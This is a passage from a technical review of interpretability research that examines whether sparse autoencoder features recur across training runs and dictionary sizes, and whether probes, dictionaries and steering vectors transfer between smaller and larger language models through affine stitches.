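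Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different measure. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average cosine over the best one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_σ(i))|

where n is the number of latents, aᵢ and b are decoder directions from the two runs, and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings σ. SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

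The 0.80 figure is an average cosine, not the share of latents that returned. If a third of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest were just below 0.7, the average would still be about 0.80, but only a third would count as shared. The real agreement was probably better. In one pair of runs that Song and colleagues examined, 83 per cent of matched latents had a cosine of at least 0.58.

Other differences also favoured agreement. Song and colleagues used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, ignored the encoder, and chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE. Their result shows how much agreement a researcher can get by aiming for it, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of SAEs trained for other purposes.

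In their seed experiments, Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and a third team described below each kept the training data in the same order across runs, which probably makes latents easier to match. Sharing the seed would be a more serious problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains an earlier finding that latents match well between neighbouring layers.

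### What the stable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance probability, the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Around half of the latents were stable, returning in at least 95 per cent of runs, and around a tenth were unstable, returning in at most 5 per cent.

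The SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. The team switched off some latents from each group and measured how much worse both became. Unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the team switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage.

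Automated explanations of unstable latents mostly described spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often described phrases, grammatical roles or topics. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88 per cent accuracy from the explanations alone.

However, a latent with a small average effect can still be important. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may be less consistent, and that researchers could therefore overlook them. Paulo and Belrose also found interpretable latents that did not return. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its matched partner was only about 0.10.

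A good explanation is not enough to show that a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the automated explanations could still score highly, but very few latents returned across seeds.

### Settings that change the level of agreement

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding to show when any two SAEs that keep exactly k latents active must learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale. The SAEs must reconstruct their input with almost no error, their encoders must recover the correct strengths, and the data must contain enough different combinations of features. Real SAEs don't meet all these conditions, because even very large ones leave a substantial reconstruction error.

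The number of latents also affects agreement between runs. On artificial data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, each run can learn a different set of good approximations. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Poor agreement between runs can therefore come from too many latents or too few, and when there are too many, the latents may still be accurate.

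No one knows how many features a real model has, and the ratio of latents to features may differ between common and rare features. Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that SAEs assign a disproportionate share of their latents to common features. On Pythia-160M, latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. This pattern fits both the quantization model and the superposition account. However, many of the latents that failed to return in Paulo and Belrose's runs were active more often than latents found in all nine.

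Several teams agree that allowing more active latents per token reduces seed stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the stable share fell from 62 to 50 per cent as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 80. Reconstruction error also fell, so researchers who choose an SAE for its low error may get a less reproducible one.

Researchers disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more stable than ReLU SAEs, an older type trained with a penalty on the total strength of latent activations. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of ReLU latents were stable, compared with 52 per cent for TopK at a similar sparsity. However, the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK was the most consistent of seven SAE types. Many latents in their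 ReLU SAE were rarely active and matched poorly between runs, which lowered its average. That may explain part of the disagreement, but the subject models and tuning also differed.

The effect of dictionary size is also less regular than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. The table shows the share of latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be stable at three layers of three models, ordered from the earliest layer to the latest.

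| Subject model (layers) | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (4, 7, 10) | 34%, 45%, 48% | 36%, 44%, 47% | 39%, 43%, 43% |
| Pythia-160M (4, 7, 10) | 42%, 51%, 46% | 56%, 57%, 53% | 63%, 32%, 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B (7, 12, 18) | 65%, 56%, 68% | 65%, 55%, 63% | 59%, 48%, 51% |

In Gemma-2-2B, larger dictionaries were less stable at every layer. In the two smaller models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, they were more stable at some layers and less stable at others. With 16,384 latents, every Gemma layer had a higher share of stable latents than any layer of the smaller models, although Gemma-2-2B has more than ten times as many parameters. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale, but this comparison gives no evidence that a larger subject model causes the divergence. It also can't show that model size improves stability, because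 it includes only one larger model, from a different family.

### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent can fail to return even when both SAEs have found the same part of activation space. Suppose one run represents a plane with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first run reconstructs the point (3, 4) with strengths of 3 and 4, and the second with strengths of 4.95 and 0.71. Both reconstructions are exact, so the two pairs have the same reconstruction error. But the best cosine between a latent in one run and a latent in the other is only 0.71.

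A cosine of 0.71 just passes the usual threshold, so a researcher would count these latents as shared, although each is an equal mix of both latents from the other run. With more dimensions, all the latents can fail to match. In four dimensions, a second set of perpendicular directions can consist of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and three others that differ from it only in the signs of their entries. Every cosine with the original axes is 0.5 or −0.5, which is below the threshold.

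Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs has this cause. They took the strongest directions among the unstable latents of one run and tested how well these accounted for the unstable latents of another. These directions did almost as well as the second run's own strongest directions. In an artificial dataset with 20 features confined to a plane and 80 spread over 32 dimensions, the 80 returned in nearly every run, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

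However, the subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for equally large samples of stable latents. A random direction would have about 59 per cent of its squared length in a 450-dimensional subspace, so we learn far less from recovering such a subspace than from recovering a plane. A researcher still wouldn't know which directions in the larger subspace correspond to concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that this mechanism accounts for every unstable latent.

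Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict a latent's stability from a single run. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. On Pythia-70m, crowding distinguished stable latents from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency. Combining six such measurements raised the AUROC to 0.869.

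Latents in crowded regions were more stable across runs than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected every run to find an isolated direction and to have more freedom in a crowded region. Because a crowded region might always contain some direction close enough to count as a match, they checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the matches appear to be real.

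This result is compatible with the subspace account, because it concerns latents that returned, while Gerasimov and colleagues were explaining latents that did not. Stable latents might be more crowded because there are more of them per dimension. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, about 1,600 unstable latents were spread over 450 to 500 effective dimensions, or three or four per dimension. The roughly 8,600 stable latents would have at least 11 per dimension even if they used all 768.

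The signs of stability found in a small model also worked well in larger ones. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on the six measurements from Pythia-70m and applied it to other models without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.846 on Pythia-160m and 0.819 on Pythia-410m, at most 0.012 below that of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 small, it did worse than chance until the team rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's typical values, which raised its AUROC to 0.772. A researcher could therefore use a small model to help judge which latents to trust in a somewhat larger one, at least within the Pythia family.

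### What changes in a larger dictionary

Changing the dictionary size tests whether a larger SAE keeps the features of a smaller one. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. They called a latent in a larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel, meaning they had no match in the SAE with 768 latents. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE reduced the reconstruction error in 628 of the 657 cases. Of the 879 latents that had a match, 598 increased the error when added, because the smaller SAE already represented their information and adding it again made the reconstruction overshoot.

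Many of the matched latents came from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. The smallest SAE had one latent for weekdays, and the SAE with 49,152 latents had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday direction was close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

The threshold can cause the method to count latents as novel when they only split an existing latent. If seven day directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.76 with their average, and the method correctly classifies them as refinements of the weekday latent. If they have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.63 with the average, and the method counts all seven as novel. Bussmann and Leask describe their threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and their counts of novel latents depend on it.

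Absorption is a related problem, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from Chanin and colleagues (2024), an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0), "lion" has the direction (0, 1), and the word "lion" produces the activation (1, 1). Reconstructing that activation takes two latents along those directions, but only one along (0.71, 0.71). An SAE that has to keep few latents active may learn the combined direction, and the L latent then doesn't activate on "lion". Anyone using the L latent to detect words that start with L would miss some of them, even though the model still represents the property.

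Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Longer training is known to increase absorption, but it made their runs agree more. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed for a different part of the network.

### The dispute over canonical features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued from these results that SAEs do not find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Stitching showed that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether latents are indivisible, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split many latents into combinations of more specific ones. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a post on the same method, traces the belief in indivisible latents partly to the word "atom",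 the usual term for a dictionary entry in sparse coding.

Splitting is a stronger objection to a canonical list of features than incompleteness is. A small dictionary would miss rare features even if such a list existed, but a broad feature on the list shouldn't disappear when the dictionary grows.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that the broad features do return if the dictionary grows further. They assume that each representation in a model is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a fixed list. If the inputs contain a rich enough mix of atoms, any shorter list that reproduces every representation exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. On this theory, an SAE too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones.

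Their proof guarantees that a dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where p_i is how often the atom occurs, T(m) is the total frequency of all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. If the frequency of the atom at rank i is proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1, then T(m) is proportional to m^(1−s), and the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(1−1/s).

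How useful this guarantee is depends on s. If s is 2, a dictionary 32 times larger has about 5.7 times as many guaranteed atoms. If s is 1.083, the value implied by Michaud and colleagues' loss exponent for Pythia, frequencies fall more slowly and the larger dictionary has only about 1.3 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the proof guarantees, so the evidence for the theory comes mainly from experiments.

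Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models. About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, and more common latents were more likely to persist. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a 2026 conference abstract on a closely related theory, also reports a stable set that grows with dictionary size.

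This result is compatible with finding many new latents in a large dictionary, because it measures what share of the small dictionary's latents persist. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or roughly 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The persistence of these common features is little evidence of how many of the remaining 98 per cent would return in another run.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether broad features return after splitting. In the 512-latent SAE, a latent for the prefix "a" responded to 96 per cent of examples beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent SAE, the corresponding latent responded to only 24 per cent of them, and a separate "ab" latent responded to 87 per cent. Larger SAEs were again better at detecting the general prefix. On average across prefixes, places and biological species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at detecting both broad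 and narrow categories.

The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones, so it may have come from allowing too few. But in the seed experiments, allowing more active latents made a dictionary less reproducible. The best number may lie between the two, and the theory assumes that the researcher has chosen it appropriately.

The theory also accounts for the meta-SAE result when features form a hierarchy. If "Monday" is active only when "weekday" is active, an SAE can subtract part of the weekday direction from the Monday direction and compensate by making the weekday latent stronger. This changes neither the reconstruction nor the inputs on which each latent is active. The list of features can therefore be unique in when each one is active, even if their directions are not unique.

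The evidence so far is stronger for a stable core of common features than for a complete canonical list. This evidence comes from embedding models, so it may not apply equally to the token-by-token activations that most seed experiments use.

### Changes in the SAE's training data

An SAE's training text determines which features are common enough for it to learn. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between any two selections, 26 to 59 per cent of latents matched, and features that were common in both were more likely to match. The SAE directions depended much less on the dataset than principal components, the directions along which the representations vary most. At most 15 per cent of principal components matched, and the median was 1 per cent.

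The highest overlaps may partly reflect shared text, because one of the five selections was the full collection from which the team drew the others. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues (2025), who instead trained SAEs on text that the subject model had generated. Cho and colleagues report that this improved seed stability, and argue that text from outside sources can be partly unlike anything the model learned.

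Latents also return more often after training on more text. On Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues compared latents that returned in both of the other runs with latents that returned in neither. The returning latents made up 15 per cent of the two groups combined after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. More training does not remove the problem entirely, since the unstable share in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

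To isolate the effect of the text, a researcher therefore needs a baseline: a repeat run on the same text with the same number of tokens. If two such runs share 60 per cent of their latents and two runs on different texts share 50 per cent, the change of text accounts for only 10 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement.

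## Moving features between small and large models

Transferring a single feature between models tests it more directly than a similarity score can. A researcher takes a direction found in one model, uses a simple learned map to convert it into a direction in another, and checks whether it still works. A truth probe must still distinguish true statements from false ones, and a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change a model's behaviour) must still change the behaviour in the same way.

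The two kinds of test can disagree, as they do for the invented models A and C from the opening section. The models' CKA is below chance. The best linear map from C to A sends (x, y) to (x + y, 0), which loses A's second number but recovers the first exactly, so A's truth probe classifies all four of C's statements correctly. A successful transfer is good evidence about that one feature but little evidence about the rest of the representation.

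### Fitting a stitch

The map between two models' activations is called a stitch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted stitches between smaller and larger models from the same family. If h_S is the small model's activation vector for a token and h_L is the large model's, written as rows, the two maps are

up(h_S) = h_S·P↑ + b↑

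down(h_L) = h_L·P↓ + b↓

For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, P↑ is a table of 2,304 by 3,584 numbers and P↓ is 3,584 by 2,304. The training loss adds up four mean squared errors (MSE):

L = MSE(up(h_S), h_L) + MSE(down(h_L), h_S) + α·MSE(down(up(h_S)), h_S) + α·MSE(up(down(h_L)), h_L)

The last two terms encourage each map to undo the other, and Chen and colleagues set α to 1. They trained the maps on ordinary web text without concept labels, so a stitch can't be tailored to the feature a researcher later uses it to transfer.

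Each test of a stitch ran text through the early layers of one model, applied the map, and used the other model to finish the prediction. The table gives the resulting losses.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
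| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models and take them as support for weak universality. That seems generous for the step from Gemma 2B into 9B, where the loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28 and the probability given to the correct next token is typically lower by a factor of 2.5. In the other direction, the loss rises from 2.52 to 2.73, and the factor is only 1.2.

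They also suggest that the smaller model limits the combined performance. This fits the GPT-2 result, where stitching small into medium gives almost the same loss as the small model alone. But in the Pythia and Gemma pairs, stitching small into large does worse than either model on its own.

The round trip in the last column helps to explain the Gemma result. It ends with the same upward map as the 2B-into-9B stitch, so both give the 9B model vectors from the same 2,304-dimensional part of its space. The 9B model's loss is 2.66 when its own activations are mapped down and back up, and 3.28 when the 2B model's activations are mapped up. The narrower space therefore accounts for at most 0.30 of the total increase of 0.92, or about a third. The rest must come from information in the 9B model's activations that a linear map can't recover from the 2B model's.

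### Moving a dictionary, and the rank limit

A stitch can also turn a small model's SAE into one for the larger model. The method maps the large model's activations down, applies the small model's SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Both maps are affine, so they merge with the SAE's encoder and decoder to form a new SAE:

W_enc′ = P↓·W_enc and b_enc′ = b↓·W_enc + b_enc

W_dec′ = W_dec·P↑ and b_dec′ = b_dec·P↑ + b↑

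P↓ changes the directions the latents detect, and P↑ changes the directions they write. The constants b↓ and b↑ only shift the whole reconstruction.

Without further training, the transferred SAEs reconstructed the larger models' activations poorly. The Gemma SAE left 21 per cent of the variance unexplained on its own model and 42 per cent after transfer. The unexplained share rose from 11 to 39 per cent for GPT-2 and from 17 to 52 per cent for Pythia.

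Part of the loss is unavoidable because the transferred SAE's weight matrices have limited rank. Suppose a small model has two dimensions and a larger one has three, and the downward map keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third. A latent that detected (1, 0) in the small model now detects (1, 0, 0). No latent can respond to a feature along (0, 0, 1), however many latents the dictionary has. In general, the detecting directions span no more dimensions than the small model has, and neither do the writing directions. In the Gemma pair, each set of directions fails to cover at least 1,280 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

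A transferred dictionary may respond to a feature that only the larger model has, because the feature can lie partly in the 2,304-dimensional subspace the dictionary covers. If the feature points in a random direction, about 64 per cent of its squared length is inside that subspace. But the transfer creates no new latents, so the dictionary can respond only through latents that represent something else in the small model. The method can therefore show that a small model's features persist in a larger model, but not what the larger model has added.

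Further training removes both restrictions, and the transferred SAE is a good starting point for it. On the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach about 90 per cent explained variance than when they started from random weights. This counts the computation for training the stitch but not the small model's SAE. They estimate that a full training run takes 12 × 10^16 operations for the larger model's SAE, 8.2 × 10^16 for the smaller model's and 0.14 × 10^16 for the stitch. Even halving the computation for the larger model's SAE would save only 6 × 10^16 operations, less than the smaller model's SAE requires, so the method reduces total computation only if the small SAE already exists or is wanted anyway.

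The advantage also seems to shrink with more training. In straight-line fits on logarithmic axes, the error fell with an exponent of 0.14 from the transferred initialization and 0.16 from a random one. For GPT-2, the exponents were 0.10 and 0.15.

The latents in these runs stayed closer to their starting directions than latents in runs that started from random weights. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stitch had put the latents near their final positions. But the starting weights influence which latents an SAE learns, so if an SAE starts from a small model's dictionary and still resembles it after training, that is weak evidence that the two models share those features.

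### Probes transfer more easily than they steer

Probes and steering vectors need different maps to move from a small model to a large one. To use a small model's probe on a large model, a researcher maps the large model's activations down to the small model's space and applies the probe there. This is equivalent to replacing the probe's direction w with w·P↓ᵀ and adjusting its constant. To use a small model's steering vector v, the researcher maps it up to v·P↑, leaving out the offset b↑ because it cancels in up(h + v) − up(h).

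Chen and colleagues tested how well probes transfer from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m on eight yes-or-no classification datasets. A probe trained on the small model's activations was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model's own activations. They also built probes from 1 to 50 SAE latents, chosen because their activity differed between positive and negative examples. After transfer, these probes beat probes built from random latents on most datasets, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. When the team kept the same latents and retrained only the classifier, it almost matched a probe that used the larger model's own SAE. The transferred latents contained the information, but the classifier weights learned on the small model did not always work well on the larger one.

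A probe transferred to a larger model can work even if the model doesn't use the information, as long as the information is linearly readable. Steering is a harder test because the transferred direction has to change the larger model's behavior.

In the steering experiment, Chen and colleagues used a vector pointing from the average activation on English text to the average on text in a target language. They set the activations' strength along this direction to its typical value for the target language, then counted how often the model answered English prompts in that language. They tested 20 languages on the Gemma pair. The table shows the percentage of responses in the target language for eight of them.

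| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 | 69 | 60 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Transfer tended to work well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues divided each transferred vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector, capped the ratio at 1, and found that the ratios clustered near 0 and 1. Some of the ratios near 1 come from a weak comparison. The 9B model's own vectors worked less than 10 per cent of the time for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, so almost any working vector would have had a ratio of 1. The ratio for Romanian is also 1, although the transferred vector worked only 1 per cent of the time,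 because the model's own vector never worked.

The two clusters still appear without this ratio. Vectors from the 2B model produced the right language more than half the time for six of the 20 languages, and at most 4 per cent of the time for 12 others.

Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in web text. Both theories of scaling would predict this, but the stitch could also be responsible, since its training text probably contained little Czech or Greek. The Greek results support the second explanation, because each model had a Greek direction that worked at least 85 per cent of the time, yet the upward map failed to connect them. Fitting a new stitch on multilingual text would show whether the original stitch or the models caused the failures.

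Steering the models to follow formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stitch handled the special tokens in chat prompts badly because its training data contained none.

### Which kinds of feature transfer

For each latent, Chen and colleagues also measured how well its contributions to the score of the correct next token in the small model correlated with those of the transferred latent in the large model.

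To separate structure from meaning, the study used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. A latent counted as structural if it was active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it was active on only some, such as one for food. In the GPT-2 pair, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

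Structural latents may do better partly because they are more common, since a latent counts as structural only if it is active on every version. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models keep a similar structural core and use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. This is plausible, but the experiment followed only the small model's latents, so it doesn't show what the extra dimensions contain.

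A few latents with known roles kept those roles in the larger model. Two latents in GPT-2 small that appear to regulate the model's confidence kept their characteristic properties in GPT-2 medium. Another latent effectively switched off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in GPT-2 small by directing the head's attention to the start of the text. It did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also helped to activate a different head, and Chen and colleagues could not explain this second effect.

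### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a general reason why stitches should work. They hypothesize that two models with the same tokenizer and training data have a pair of layers, one in each model, whose activations are approximately related by an affine map. In their account, a universal set of features exists in a space with more dimensions than either model's, and each model projects that space linearly into its own. If the same features are active with the same strengths in both models, the models' activations are two projections of the same vector.

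A linear map may not connect the two projections, because to get from the small model's activations to the large model's, it would first have to undo the small model's projection. If that projection turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 2), no linear map can recover the 3 unless it is predictable from the other two numbers. When few features are active at once, a nonlinear sparse method such as an SAE might recover them. Results from Bello and colleagues are consistent with this. They used vectors from the 2B model to steer Gemma-2-9B towards capital letters, French and mentions of dogs. Steering worked better when they mapped the strengths of the small model's SAE latents into the 9B model than when they mapped its activations.

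Their most direct test of a universal feature space is less convincing. They took SAEs with 16,384 latents for each Gemma model and tried to write the 2B decoder as a linear transformation of the 9B decoder. The remaining error was about 114, far smaller than for random matrices. But the error depends on the length of the decoder's directions, which SAE training commonly sets to 1. If it did so here, two unrelated decoders would leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584), or 113, so the result would be no better than chance. The test also assumes that latents with the same index in the two SAEs correspond to each other, and there is no reason to expect that.

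The steering results are stronger evidence. Bello and colleagues took a vector that controls how often a chat model refuses requests and transferred it between the 2B and 9B models, in both directions. They report that the transferred vector had the same effect as the target model's own, though they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength.

They also steered the 9B model on a set of multiple-choice tasks and measured how much it preferred one answer to the other on each question. Its preferences when steered with a vector from the 2B model were highly correlated with its preferences when steered with its own vector. But the same model answers the same questions in both cases, so the correlation would be perfect even if neither vector had any effect. Correlating the changes that each vector causes would be a better test.

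According to Bello and colleagues, concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a non-linear map.

### Matching latents by when they are active

Researchers can also look for corresponding latents in SAEs trained separately on each model. Since the models share no axes, Lan and colleagues ran the same text through both and paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with none of their five most activating tokens in common, and pairs that reused a latent. About 20 per cent of the pairs typically remained.

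They then used two scores to measure how similarly the paired latents were arranged in the two decoders. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the strongest directions in each space and measures how well linear combinations of them can correlate. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between latents in one space with the corresponding distances in the other. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

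Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, and beating it shows only that the pairs are related to some degree. The score of 0.70 covers only the fifth of pairs that passed the filters. The matching used only 22,500 tokens for 16,384 latents, so many rare latents would have been active on just a few tokens, and some of their best matches could be accidental.

The gap between the SVCCA and RSA scores suggests that the decoders are related by a general linear map much more than by a rotation, because SVCCA allows each space to be stretched as well as rotated, while stretching changes the distances that RSA compares. This fits the success of affine stitches but not a version of weak universality that allows only rotations.

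*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to more layers of the two Gemma models. SVCCA similarity peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, while random baselines were between 0.005 and 0.034. RSA similarity reached at most 0.22. As in the earlier work, the middle layers matched best.

Son and colleagues also compared groups of latents for related concepts. Latents for emotions and time together scored 0.62, compared with 0.13 when shuffled within the group, but those for countries and people scored only 0.03, below their shuffled score of 0.13. They suggest this is because models are unlikely to group countries with people, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and they compared different layers in the two cases. Lan and colleagues had also found no significant match for country latents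 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, so the low score may reflect a real difference between models.

Son and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that researchers could build tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. SVCCA ignores the linear map between the two models' spaces, but a probe or steering vector built on one model would need that map to work in the other.

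### Different families and larger size ratios

All these comparisons pair a small and a large model from the same family, with a shared tokenizer and similar training data. The larger model is also only about two to four times the size of the smaller one. The successes could therefore depend on the shared data, and the method might fail across a larger difference in size.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested similarly sized models from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They fitted affine maps on neutral text and used them to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between the models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's advantage over chance. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90, a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.84 keeps 85 per cent.

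When moved between models, steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Even within a single model, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for steering it.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one dictionary for four base models at once. The models have about a billion parameters each and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because their tokenizers differ, the paper compares activations at points where all four models have finished the same stretch of text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent is meant to represent the same feature in all four.

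The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs did. For all 12 ordered pairs of models, it also reconstructed one model's activations from the other's better than the best affine stitch did. Some of this agreement arises because training rewards the models for using the same latents. A fairer test is to freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder and decoder for a new model. This method reconstructed the activations of Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from an unrelated developer, about as well as the model's own SAE did.

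The latents' effects on the models agreed less well than their meanings. The average correlation between models was only 0.52 for scores of how each latent relates to a model's input, and 0.48 for its output. Separate encoders and decoders avoid the rank limit of a stitch, so the method could in principle compare a small model with a much wider one. However, Ognev and colleagues have not tested it on larger models.

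The largest size ratio between source and target models comes from a steering experiment. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model check its own reasoning less often, then used affine maps to transfer it to larger Qwen3 models. The largest has 235 billion parameters, about 138 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B, although it uses only about 22 billion for each token. On 400 mathematics problems, the direction shortened output by 30 to 35 per cent at all four model sizes tested.

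This is good evidence that a steering direction can transfer across a much larger size gap than the one between the Gemma models, but it covers only one behaviour in one model family. Vitenko also tuned the strength separately for each model, and accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size. Shorter reasoning is a fairly coarse effect, so the result is weaker evidence about whether more specific features, such as the ones for Czech or Greek that failed to transfer between the Gemma models, would transfer across the same gap.

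## Following individual features and circuits across sizes and training

Stitching can't reveal features that only a larger model has. To find them, researchers can choose a feature in advance, such as "this text is in French", and look for it separately in every model of a family. They can look for a mechanism in the same way, or search the saved checkpoints of a single training run instead of models of different sizes. The main comparisons across sizes date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly used models that are small by current standards. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow features through training instead.

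### Sparse probes in seven Pythia models

A sparse probe is a linear probe restricted to k entries of the activation vector, so it also measures how few neurons are enough to detect a property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, testing more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations.

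The probes read neurons inside the feedforward layers. Each of these neurons applies a non-linear function to its own input, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. No such function acts on each entry of the vector that passes between layers, so there is less reason to expect any one entry to mean something by itself.

Gurnee and colleagues started with probes that used 256 neurons, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this until only one neuron was left. They scored each probe by F1:

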